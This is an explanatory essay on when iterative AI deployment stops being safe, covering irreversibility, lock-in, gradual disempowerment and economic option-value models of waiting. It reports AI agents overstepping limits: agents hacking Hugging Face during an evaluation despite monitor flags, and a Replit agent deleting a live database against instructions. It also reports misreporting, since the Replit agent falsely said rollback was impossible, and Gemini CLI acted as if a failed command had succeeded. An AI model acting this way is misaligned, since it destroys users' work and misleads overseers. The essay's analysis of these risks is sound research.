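# When Iterative Deployment of AI Stops Being Safe: Irreversible Failure and the Value of Waiting

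## What iterative deployment is and where it came from

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing artificial intelligence (AI) systems in steps of increasing capability or access, and using what each step reveals to make the next one safer. A developer tests a system, releases it to a limited group of people, watches what goes wrong and corrects the faults, then gives more people access or releases a stronger system. The developer does not wait for proof that a system is safe before releasing it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, treats the practice as a principle of its safety work.

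Most engineering proceeds by trial and correction, and critics of iterative deployment generally accept this. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth grants that humanity probably survives AI's problems if they can be solved this way. He worries about the cases where this process fails. Much of the dispute is about how common those cases are and whether anyone could recognise one in advance.

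### The loop

The loop has four steps: release a system to some users, observe what happens, fix the faults, and widen access. OpenAI went through all four with GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce its own). In June 2020 the company began offering GPT-3 to developers and researchers through an API, which let outside programs send requests to the model running on the company's computers. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), access started as a private beta with few users. Staff reviewed what customers planned to build, limited how much they could generate and how fast, and studied safety incidents in detail. OpenAI dropped the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

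OpenAI had expected people to use GPT-3 for influence operations (organised political disinformation). Earlier operations of that kind relied on people writing long misleading texts, so the company capped the length of the model's output. A pilot with a few customers then showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. Meanwhile, OpenAI caught hundreds of actors misusing the model, and most of the misuse it found was of kinds it had not prepared for, such as promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. Laboratory work alone would probably not have revealed this. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), also from OpenAI, bases its general case for iterative deployment on the same point, that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." However, the GPT-3 account is a company's report on its own product, and it doesn't estimate how much misuse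 went undetected.

A developer can widen deployment by giving the same model to more people or by giving the same people a more capable model. A fault that turns up among a thousand users of one model will very likely turn up among a million. It is less clear how much the developer can learn from it about the next model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

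### Three conditions

Iterative deployment makes systems safer only if people notice a failure, can still respond to it, and fix it before deploying the next, more capable system.

A developer can miss a failure even when its monitoring tools flag it. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity weeks earlier, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

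The ability to respond depends partly on where the system is. A developer can alter or switch off a model on its own computers, but not copies that others run from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Far worse failures would disable the people or institutions that have to make the repairs. OpenAI itself lists risks that run up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, says the reason for deploying weaker systems first is to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The company and its critics therefore agree that people must remain able to respond, but disagree about whether practice on weaker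 systems helps to secure that.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and differ little from one another. He doubted that OpenAI's releases fit this description, since some of its systems differ greatly from earlier ones. A timely fix can also be the wrong one. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes developers who use a failure to find the underlying problem from those who repeatedly patch the marginal issue. Patching would still reduce incident counts for a while, so the two approaches are hard to tell apart from outside.

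### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI first released a language model in stages in 2019. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld it because, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published a smaller version instead, which MIT Technology Review put at about 8 percent of the full size. In May it announced a policy of "staged release", the gradual release of a family of models, so that people would have time to assess each one and its effects before the next appeared.

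OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model nine months after the first release. Between stages, outside partners studied the larger versions. In August, OpenAI still planned to publish the full model. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version might change that plan, but it didn't specify a threshold for either.

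The findings were mixed. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the scores rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 and then 6.91 for the two larger ones. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate extremist propaganda. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that the company could not be aware of all threats.

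That concession matters because OpenAI had published the weights of each version, so it could not watch what people did with them or withdraw a version. Each stage informed the decision about the next size but could not fix the version already released. By August, more than five groups had also told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, so holding back the full model could delay access for only a limited time. The 2020 API gave OpenAI much more control than staged release had, because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could now observe how people used the model and act on what it saw, which made all four steps of the loop possible.

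ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, free and open to the public. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems" and asked users to report problems the company didn't already know about. OpenAI expected the release to be a small step. According to a press account quoted by the software developer Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Ten times that number, one million people, used it within five days. A developer chooses what to release but only partly controls how many people use it.

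In a March 2025 post, OpenAI described iterative deployment as a principle it had adopted because it had come to see AI progress as continuous. It attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its older view that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that is generally smarter than people) would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led the company's policy research, objected on X that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that nobody had based it on a belief in sudden jumps, as Nolan reports. He worried that treating past caution as a mistake would put the burden of proof on those warning of danger, so a company would keep releasing models until someone produced overwhelming evidence that the danger was imminent.

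The 2019 posts support Brundage's account, since OpenAI justified the staged release by the risk of misuse and made no argument in them about how AGI would arrive. Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, gives a slightly different account in *Our principles*. He calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but credits it with leading OpenAI to the strategy, which he describes as "one of the most important things we've figured out". But a little over four months later, in September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

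### Use inside the laboratory

So far "release" has meant release to outsiders, but a company also deploys a system when its own staff use it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first.

Internal use has some of the advantages of a small trial, since the users are few and the company knows who they are. In other ways it is riskier than a public launch. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often run versions without the training to refuse harmful requests, and that an internal system may be able to change code or start training other models. Internal use is also harder for outsiders to observe. A public product generates user reports, press coverage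 and independent research, whereas regulators learn about an internal one mainly from what the company decides to disclose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable systems) requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper object that the law provides no independent way to verify what developers say.

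A company can run the whole loop without any outside users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and restored limited access. Some such failures cause harm outside the company. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation, which is arguably not deployment at all, and the first victim was another company.

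### Expected value, discounting and updating

Whether another step is worth taking depends on its benefits and harms, which are uncertain. Economists use three tools for such choices, and we can introduce them with one hypothetical system.

Suppose that a year of full use of the system brings a benefit *b* of 10, in arbitrary units, whether or not the system is harmful. If it is harmful, it also does damage *d* of 60 a year. The developer puts the probability that it is harmful, *μ*, at 0.1. The expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability, which is *b* − *μd* = 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 a year. This is above zero, so on these figures alone release looks worthwhile. The actual result, however, would be 10 a year if the system is harmless and −50 a year if it is harmful.

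Discounting compares outcomes in different years, usually by giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. The discount factor *δ* sets how much less. With *δ* = 0.9, a benefit of 10 that arrives next year counts as 9 today. Delaying a benefit therefore lowers its value even when nothing is permanently lost. Discounting also gives less weight to distant damage, which makes the choice of *δ* contentious when the damage might be permanent.

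Updating means changing a probability when evidence comes in. The probability before the evidence is the prior, here 0.1, and the probability after it is the posterior. Imagine 100 systems like this one, of which 10 are harmful. A trial exposes a serious fault in 8 of the 10 harmful systems and raises a false alarm for 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Of the 17 systems with an alarm, 8 are harmful, so an alarm raises the probability that the system is harmful from 0.1 to 8/17, or about 0.47. The expected value of full use then falls from 4 to about −18 a year, so the developer should stop. If the trial raises no alarm, the probability drops to 2/83, or about 0.02, and the case for release becomes stronger.

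For the release itself, *x* is the share of full deployment and *η* is the probability that nobody can undo the deployment.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *b* | benefit per period | 10 |
| *d* | damage per period if the system is harmful | 60 |
| *μ* | probability that the system is harmful | 0.1 before the trial |
| *δ* | discount factor | 0.9 |
| *η* | probability that deployment cannot be undone | 0 |
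| *x* | share of full deployment | 0.01 in the trial, 1 in full use |

If benefit and damage both shrink in proportion to *x*, a harmful system loses 0.5 a year in a trial at one percent of full deployment, compared with 50 a year at full deployment. (Some harms do not shrink this way. For example, a thief needs only one copy of the weights.) The case for iterative deployment is strongest when *η* is zero, because the developer can run the trial, withdraw the system after an alarm and lose very little. With a higher *η*, the same alarm may come when withdrawal is no longer possible. The developer then cannot act on what the trial revealed, and the damage continues year after year.

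## What makes a harm irreversible

A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost more than anybody would pay. Taken too literally, this definition covers every loss, because time runs in one direction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets that afternoon back. Delaying an oil project by five years also permanently deprives people of the oil they would have used in the meantime. Waiting therefore causes permanent losses too, and the fact that a release has some permanent effect is not an argument against it.

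Calling a harm "irreversible" is useful once we say what people need to get back. In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) defines an action as reversible to the extent that people can restore how well things worked before. After a fire, for example, a new school may work as well as the old one, unless people valued the old building itself. For Verbruggen, the degree of reversibility depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action (which can change over time), and whether an acceptable substitute exists. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a review of environmental research, found that 74.7 percent of the articles that made substantive use of these terms did not define them.

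How irreversible a harm from AI deployment is depends mostly on the cost of return and on *η*, the chance that return fails. The hypothetical system discussed earlier loses 50 a year if it is harmful. If the developer withdraws it after one year and spends 20 on repairs in the next, the total loss in today's terms is 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68. If nobody can ever withdraw it, the discounted losses of 50, 45, 40.5 and so on add up to 500. Many real cases probably fall between these two, because withdrawal is possible but slow or incomplete.

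Withdrawing a system does not always undo what it did. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a drug and the patient dies. The developer can take the chatbot offline within the hour, so *η* is close to zero, but no amount of spending on repairs can bring the patient back.

### Severity, delay and uncertainty

Whether a harm is irreversible is a separate question from how bad it is, though people often say "irreversible" when they mean "very bad". The United Nations climate convention, which Sunstein quotes, distinguishes the two by referring to "serious or irreversible damage". For example, a nationwide power cut is serious but engineers can end it, while losing the only copy of a family photograph is minor but permanent.

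A small permanent harm can still outweigh a large temporary one. With a discount factor of *δ* = 0.9, a permanent harm of 5 a year adds up to 50, as much as a harm of 50 that lasts one year. With *δ* = 0.99, the same permanent harm adds up to 500, which is why the choice of *δ* is contentious.

Whether a harm can be reversed is also a separate question from how soon someone notices it. A fault may go unnoticed for a year and then take an afternoon to fix, while a company that accidentally publishes a secret may notice within minutes and still be unable to take it back. Delay often makes a harm harder to reverse, though, because old backups expire and staff who knew the previous way of working leave.

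Irreversibility is separate from uncertainty about whether a system is harmful (*μ*). A developer can be sure that it will never get published weights back and have little idea whether the model is dangerous. It can also know about a fault that it is able to repair whenever it chooses. Sunstein's argument for giving something up to stay flexible requires both a loss that people could not reverse and doubt about how large or likely that loss is.

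### Deaths, weights and published findings

Death is the clearest case of permanent harm, and extinction is the death of a whole species. Sunstein argues that environmentalists who call extinction irreversible often mean that a species is different in kind from whatever might replace it, rather than that its loss reduces flexibility. Its value need not be infinite for this to be true. In Verbruggen's terms, the species has no substitute. Human extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

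As with GPT-2, downloadable model weights "cannot be recalled" after release, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that copies spread quickly and that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards. A developer can publish a better model later, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it, so for practical purposes *η* is 1.

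Publishing a model's weights is permanent but not necessarily harmful. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, warns that developers effectively lose control over how people use such models, but it also lists benefits. For example, hospitals can run a model without sending patient data to another company, and developers can adapt one to regions that the original maker neglected. Permanence also protects these users, because no company can take the model away.

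Knowledge is just as hard to take back once it spreads. While testing models they had not yet released, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptography that helps keep the internet secure. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them, and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

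Full disclosure would be the irreversible step here, because the companies could not retract the methods once they were published. The weaknesses themselves can be remedied by moving to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards built on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Keeping the methods secret leaves them the option of publishing after the move.

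However, secrecy helps only for a limited time. The statement itself notes that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and anyone who reads it learns that there is something to find. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the week's conflicting warnings had already rattled markets. There may also be damage that no migration can fix. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as digital signatures, someone who has stored other people's encrypted messages could read them years later.

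Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Nobody can take back those findings either, but an irreversible act is dangerous only if it can damage something, and these attacks affected no systems in actual use.

### Dependence on a system

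A developer may be able to switch a system off and still find that its users cannot easily do without it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, though many people had become attached to the older model. It restored GPT-4o within 24 hours after paying customers protested (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*). When OpenAI announced a second attempt to remove the model, it explained that some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model (OpenAI, 2026).

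On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and this time it did not reverse the decision. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model, and the company said that its newer models had made the change workable. The #keep4o movement still objected, calling the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the model would remain available to outside programs through the API.

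By the definition, this deployment was therefore reversible, though reversing it imposed a loss on users that shrank between August and February as substitutes improved. The size of the loss depended on what each person valued. Someone who used GPT-4o to generate ideas could switch to another model that did this well, but no other model could replace it for someone attached to GPT-4o itself.

The case is also mild, because OpenAI was replacing one chatbot with another and could wait six months. We don't know how the company would respond to protests if it had to withdraw a dangerous model quickly while millions of people relied on it and had nothing else to use. A government department that had dismissed the staff who once did the work would find it much harder to go back, and this would probably get harder every year.

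### Losing the means of repair

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent ignored an instruction not to change any code, deleted the live database, and then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. According to The Stack, Replit's own introductory documentation had said that a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reported, but the OECD's AI incident monitor entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), recorded "permanent data loss".

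The deletion was serious but reversible, and the agent was wrong to call it irreversible. Such a mistake can make a reversible harm permanent. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, the data might well have stayed lost. An estimate of *η* is only as good as the knowledge of whoever makes it, and a system that has just failed is a poor source of such estimates.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* also describes a case that ended worse than Lemkin's. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and moved each file to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for files that no longer existed. Vanlightly concludes that people have to prepare for recovery by keeping backups and logs outside the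 agent's control. *η* therefore depends partly on choices people make before anything goes wrong. After the deletion in Lemkin's case, Replit separated development databases from live ones and improved its rollback tools.

An error can also destroy the channel through which people would have corrected it, as when a faulty command cut off the Viking 1 lander on Mars from its controllers on Earth. A society corrects its errors through channels such as elections, courts, a free press and people who know how to do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses this idea to define permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. People could still hold formal authority, but their votes and signatures would change nothing. By this definition, an AI system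 that takes over a task from people is not an existential concern as long as people can still revise the arrangement.

### Lock-in

Past regimes have tried to make themselves permanent and failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) attributes such failures to foreign invasion, leaders dying and their successors wanting something else, new technology changing people's values, and soldiers and officials turning against the government. It argues that AGI could remove each of these causes, so that an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

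Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Written constitutions leave later readers to guess what the founders would have thought about new problems. An institution with AGI could store artificial minds that understood its goals and could answer questions about situations nobody had foreseen. It could also keep many copies in different places, since the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially as their number grows.

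The institution would also need to keep acting on those goals. AI systems could replace the human officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse orders. If the systems' values drifted as they learned, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system and ask it to judge difficult decisions, or take a majority vote among several copies with different experiences.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Here Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber any opponents, and watch people closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction or founding a rival power.

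Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving goals and preventing overthrow are solid. They are less sure that AI systems could be given the right goals and kept to them, and admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible, and say little about how likely it is. The assumption of dominance is very important, because gaining that much power may be the hardest part. Still, if the argument holds, people can no longer rely on the traditional reassurance that bad governments eventually fall.

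Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he listed his earlier discussion of lock-in among the weakest points of his case and called it "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail about the technology, but less about the politics.

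Lock-in need not be bad. People might want to make basic human rights permanent, or permanently ban weapons that could end civilisation, and some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in something worse. Lock-in also need not happen at a single moment. A government could make itself secure for a few decades, use that time to become secure for a few centuries, and decide only later what to preserve.

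### How reversible steps add up

Gradual disempowerment, an idea Jan Kulveit and colleagues put forward in 2025, is a version of this process that nobody plans. In their account, people lose influence because society needs them less. This happens without AI systems seizing power, and it doesn't require a sudden jump in their abilities. AI systems replace workers and then the people who make business decisions. AI-generated material comes to shape culture. States that no longer depend on their citizens' work have less reason to listen to them. Each change makes the others easier, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

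*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control as the compounding effect of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational for whoever makes them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains how this could become permanent. Institutions treat human judgement as a slow and expensive bottleneck, so they delegate more. People then lose the skills they no longer practise, and eventually nobody is competent to challenge the systems' decisions. Both papers present arguments about what could happen, without measurements showing that it has begun.

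Steps that are reversible one at a time can add up to a state that is not. In a hypothetical agency, clerks at ten offices process claims by hand. One by one, the offices hand the work to an AI system and let their clerks go. To return to manual work, an office would need to borrow three experienced clerks to train new ones. Each office that still works by hand can spare one clerk, and nobody outside the agency knows the job. Once eight offices have switched, the remaining two can lend only two clerks, so none of the eight can return to manual work.

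After seven offices have switched, the other three can still lend three clerks between them. One office could return, train its own staff and help the next, until all seven were back. After the eighth office switches, only two clerks are available, too few for any office to return. The eighth manager made the same decision as the previous seven, with the same savings and probably the same assurance that the office could always go back. That decision raised *η* from 0 to 1 for all eight offices. Someone reviewing each handover separately would have missed this unless they counted the trained clerks remaining elsewhere.

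Real societies have more ways to reverse course than this agency does, and people inside them would object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes this its main criticism of the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Jedlička finds that both include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the strikes, political movements and changes of opinion that would push the other way. He thinks that people decide whether to use what technology makes possible, so the path is likely to branch or reverse.

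In the agency, clerks might strike after the third handover, or a newspaper might notice after the fifth. The disagreement is largely about whether resistance would come while there are still enough clerks to go back. Jedlička is surely right that people will resist some of what AI does to them, but resistance can also make going back harder. The GPT-4o campaigners organised quickly and made OpenAI change course within a day, and they were campaigning to keep an AI system. Jedlička himself includes attachment and lock-in among the social forces that will shape the outcome.

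Other critics expect power to end up with a few people. They argue that if AI systems mostly do what their owners want, the owners will notice when things go wrong and can change how they use the systems. Defenders of the gradual account reply that a chief executive who sees that the company is doing harm may be unable to stop while competitors carry on. Even if the critics are right about who ends up in charge, the change could be irreversible, because a small group with loyal AI systems would no longer need the cooperation of the soldiers, officials and workers who have helped bring down such groups in the past.

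## The value of waiting for information

Waiting has value when people expect to learn more and could not undo what they would do today. Economists worked out how to measure this value in the 1970s, mostly by thinking about land use. A government that leaves a forest standing this year can still build a road through it next year, but once it builds the road, it cannot get the old forest back. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring highway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average take the irreversible step too often, even if they don't mind risk. He called this the "irreversibility effect".

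In the same year, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the term "quasi-option value" for the value that such planners overlook. Fisher (1997) later explained in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they added "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for a different value that depended on people's dislike of risk.

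### Learning before choosing

The basic model has two periods and one tract of wild land. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out a version in *Option Value* in which a planner can permanently develop the land in either period. At the start, the planner knows what development would bring in the first period but not in the second. By the second period, research will have established what each use of the land is worth, regardless of what the planner did in the first.

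Suppose two planners both leave the land alone at first. One expects no news, so she picks whichever second-period use looks better on average. The other reads the research and picks whichever use has turned out to be better. Quasi-option value is the second planner's expected gain minus the first's, or E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]), where *D* and *P* are the second-period benefits of development and preservation and E means the expected value. It is never negative, because the second planner could always ignore the research and choose as the first does. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, interprets it as a value of information that is conditional on holding back, since a planner who has already paved the land gains nothing from the research.

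Fisher and Hanemann's example is a wild relative of corn that grows high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. The plant is perennial, so breeders might be able to use it to make corn cheaper to grow. They gave preservation a 25 percent chance of producing any benefit. On their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, but quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. The larger future benefits of development don't justify developing at once, because a planner who waits can still develop later and receive them.

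### The option to build later

Businesses face a similar choice when they build factories. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat an opportunity to invest as a kind of financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives a simple example. A firm can build a widget factory for $800, and the factory will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year.

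If the firm builds now, it expects revenue worth $1,100 in today's money and a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86, which is the real option value. Building now "kills" the option, as Pindyck puts it, and the firm should count that loss among the costs of the factory.

The $86 is the gain from learning the price minus the cost of delay. If the firm waited a year and then built regardless of the price, the project would be worth about $273, which is $27 less than building now. Seeing the price first lets the firm avoid building in the bad case, which adds about $114, the quasi-option value. Subtracting the $27 gives the $86, apart from rounding.

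If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because the revenue it would lose by waiting is worth more than the chance to avoid a mistake. Pindyck adds that some firms cannot wait, for example because a lease is about to expire or a competitor is about to take a market with room for only one firm.

### Releasing an AI system now or later

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Take the earlier hypothetical system with simpler numbers: a benefit *b* of 1 per period, damage *d* of 4, a probability of harm *μ* of 0.2, a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, and only two periods. A harmless system is worth 1 per period and a harmful one −3. By the start of the second period, everyone will know whether the system is harmful, even if the developer has not released it, perhaps because researchers will have finished studying it. (The answer changes if only real use can reveal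 the harm.) Suppose first that nobody can undo a release.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Wait, then deploy only if harmless | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.72 |
| Wait, then deploy without new information | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

Deploying now has an expected value of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 per period, or 0.38 over both, so a developer who could only deploy now or never would deploy. A developer who waits gets nothing in the first period, but in the second can release the system if it is harmless, which has probability 0.8, and drop it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.72.

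Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with information minus the value of waiting without it, or 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54. Real option value is the value of the best plan that allows waiting minus the value of the best now-or-never choice, or 0.72 − 0.38 = 0.34. A developer should be willing to give up to 0.34 for the ability to wait.

Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), published in 2014 as *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the quasi-option value and the real option value are related. Traeger introduces a third quantity, the "simple option value", which is the value of being able to act later without having learned anything, here 0.18. The developer should deploy now only if the value of deploying now (0.38) is greater than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value (0.54 + 0.18 = 0.72). When waiting is worth more, as it is here,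 the real option value is the difference (0.72 − 0.38 = 0.34).

The economist Fisher argued that the two option values were equivalent, but his proof cancels the first-period terms on both sides, which works only if a person with no prospect of learning would also hold back. In the AI example that person would deploy, so the values differ. Mensink and Requate pointed out in 2005 that the two values are not the same, and Traeger worked out the general relationship between them.

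The difference matters because a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. Suppose the probability of harm, *μ*, is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Learning is still useful to anyone who waits, and the quasi-option value is 0.27. But waiting is worth 0.81, while deploying immediately is worth 1.14 even though it can't be undone, so the real option value is zero. With these numbers, deploying immediately is the right choice whenever *μ* is below about 0.15.

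In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) correct another economist, A. Myrick Freeman, for confusing quasi-option value with the whole net benefit of preservation. They quote the original article, in which Arrow and Fisher wrote that planners should still weigh an irreversible project's reduced benefits "against costs in the usual way". They agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of analysing the decision properly and cannot be estimated separately beforehand. Someone who has already compared all the plans, including waiting, should not add a bonus for caution, since this would count the advantage of waiting twice.

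A real option value of zero can mean that the developer should deploy now, but Traeger notes that it can also mean that the project should never go ahead. If the system were certain to be harmful, for instance, the option to wait would have no value.

### When people can sometimes undo a release

If the developer can always withdraw the system, deploying now is worth 0.92, which is the average first-period gain of 0.2 plus the 0.72 value of still having the same choice in the second period. Deploying now is worth 0.2 more than waiting because, in this example, the developer learns nothing by waiting that it would not have learned anyway.

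For the cases in between, let *η* be the probability that nobody can undo the deployment. The two plans are then worth:

- deploy now: (*b* − *μd*) + *δ*[(1 − *μ*)*b* + *μη*(*b* − *d*)]
- wait: *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

Both plans include the second-period benefit of a harmless system, so it cancels. What remains is the rule that the developer should deploy now if

*b* − *μd* ≥ *δμη*(*d* − *b*).

The left side is the average gain from using the system in the period before anyone knows whether it is harmful. The right side is the expected loss from a harmful system that cannot be withdrawn. The system is harmful with probability *μ*, and withdrawal fails with probability *η*. The loss is then *d* − *b*, since even a harmful system provides its benefit, and it is discounted by *δ* because it comes one period later.

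With the numbers above, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.54*η*, so deploying now is better than waiting when *η* is below 0.2/0.54, or about 0.37. Deploying now is worth 0.81 at *η* = 0.2, which is more than waiting is worth, but only 0.65 at *η* = 0.5, which is less. The 0.54 is the quasi-option value again. A developer who deploys now has probability *η* of being unable to use what it later learns, so it should deploy now only if the immediate gain is at least *η* times the quasi-option value.

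The cutoff is as high as 0.37 only because the example ends after two periods, so a permanent mistake lasts just one period after people discover it. Suppose instead that the periods go on forever and that a failed withdrawal is final. Waiting still gives up one period's average gain of 0.2, but a developer stuck with a harmful system now loses 3 in every later period. The cutoff falls to about 0.04, so a developer that is 95 percent sure it could withdraw the system should wait. Few developers could estimate *η* accurately enough to be confident whether it is above or below a cutoff this low.

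Slow research raises the cutoff again. If it took ten periods to find out whether the system was harmful, the cutoff would be about 0.62. If it took fourteen or more, the developer should deploy at once even if the release was certain to be permanent, because too much benefit would be lost while waiting for the answer. A pause is therefore worth much more if somebody uses it to study the system. In the two-period example, a pause in which nobody learns anything is worth 0.18, less than half as much as deploying immediately.

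Costly withdrawal has a similar effect to uncertain withdrawal. In the two-period example, waiting is better if withdrawing the system costs the developer more than about 1.1, even though the developer can always withdraw it (*η* is zero).

### Whether more learning means more caution

When a choice is all-or-nothing, people should be more careful about taking an irreversible step if they expect to learn more later. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves that if holding back is right when people expect a little information, it is also right when they expect more, because the extra information makes waiting more valuable but doesn't help someone who has already committed. The proof does not depend on people's attitudes toward risk.

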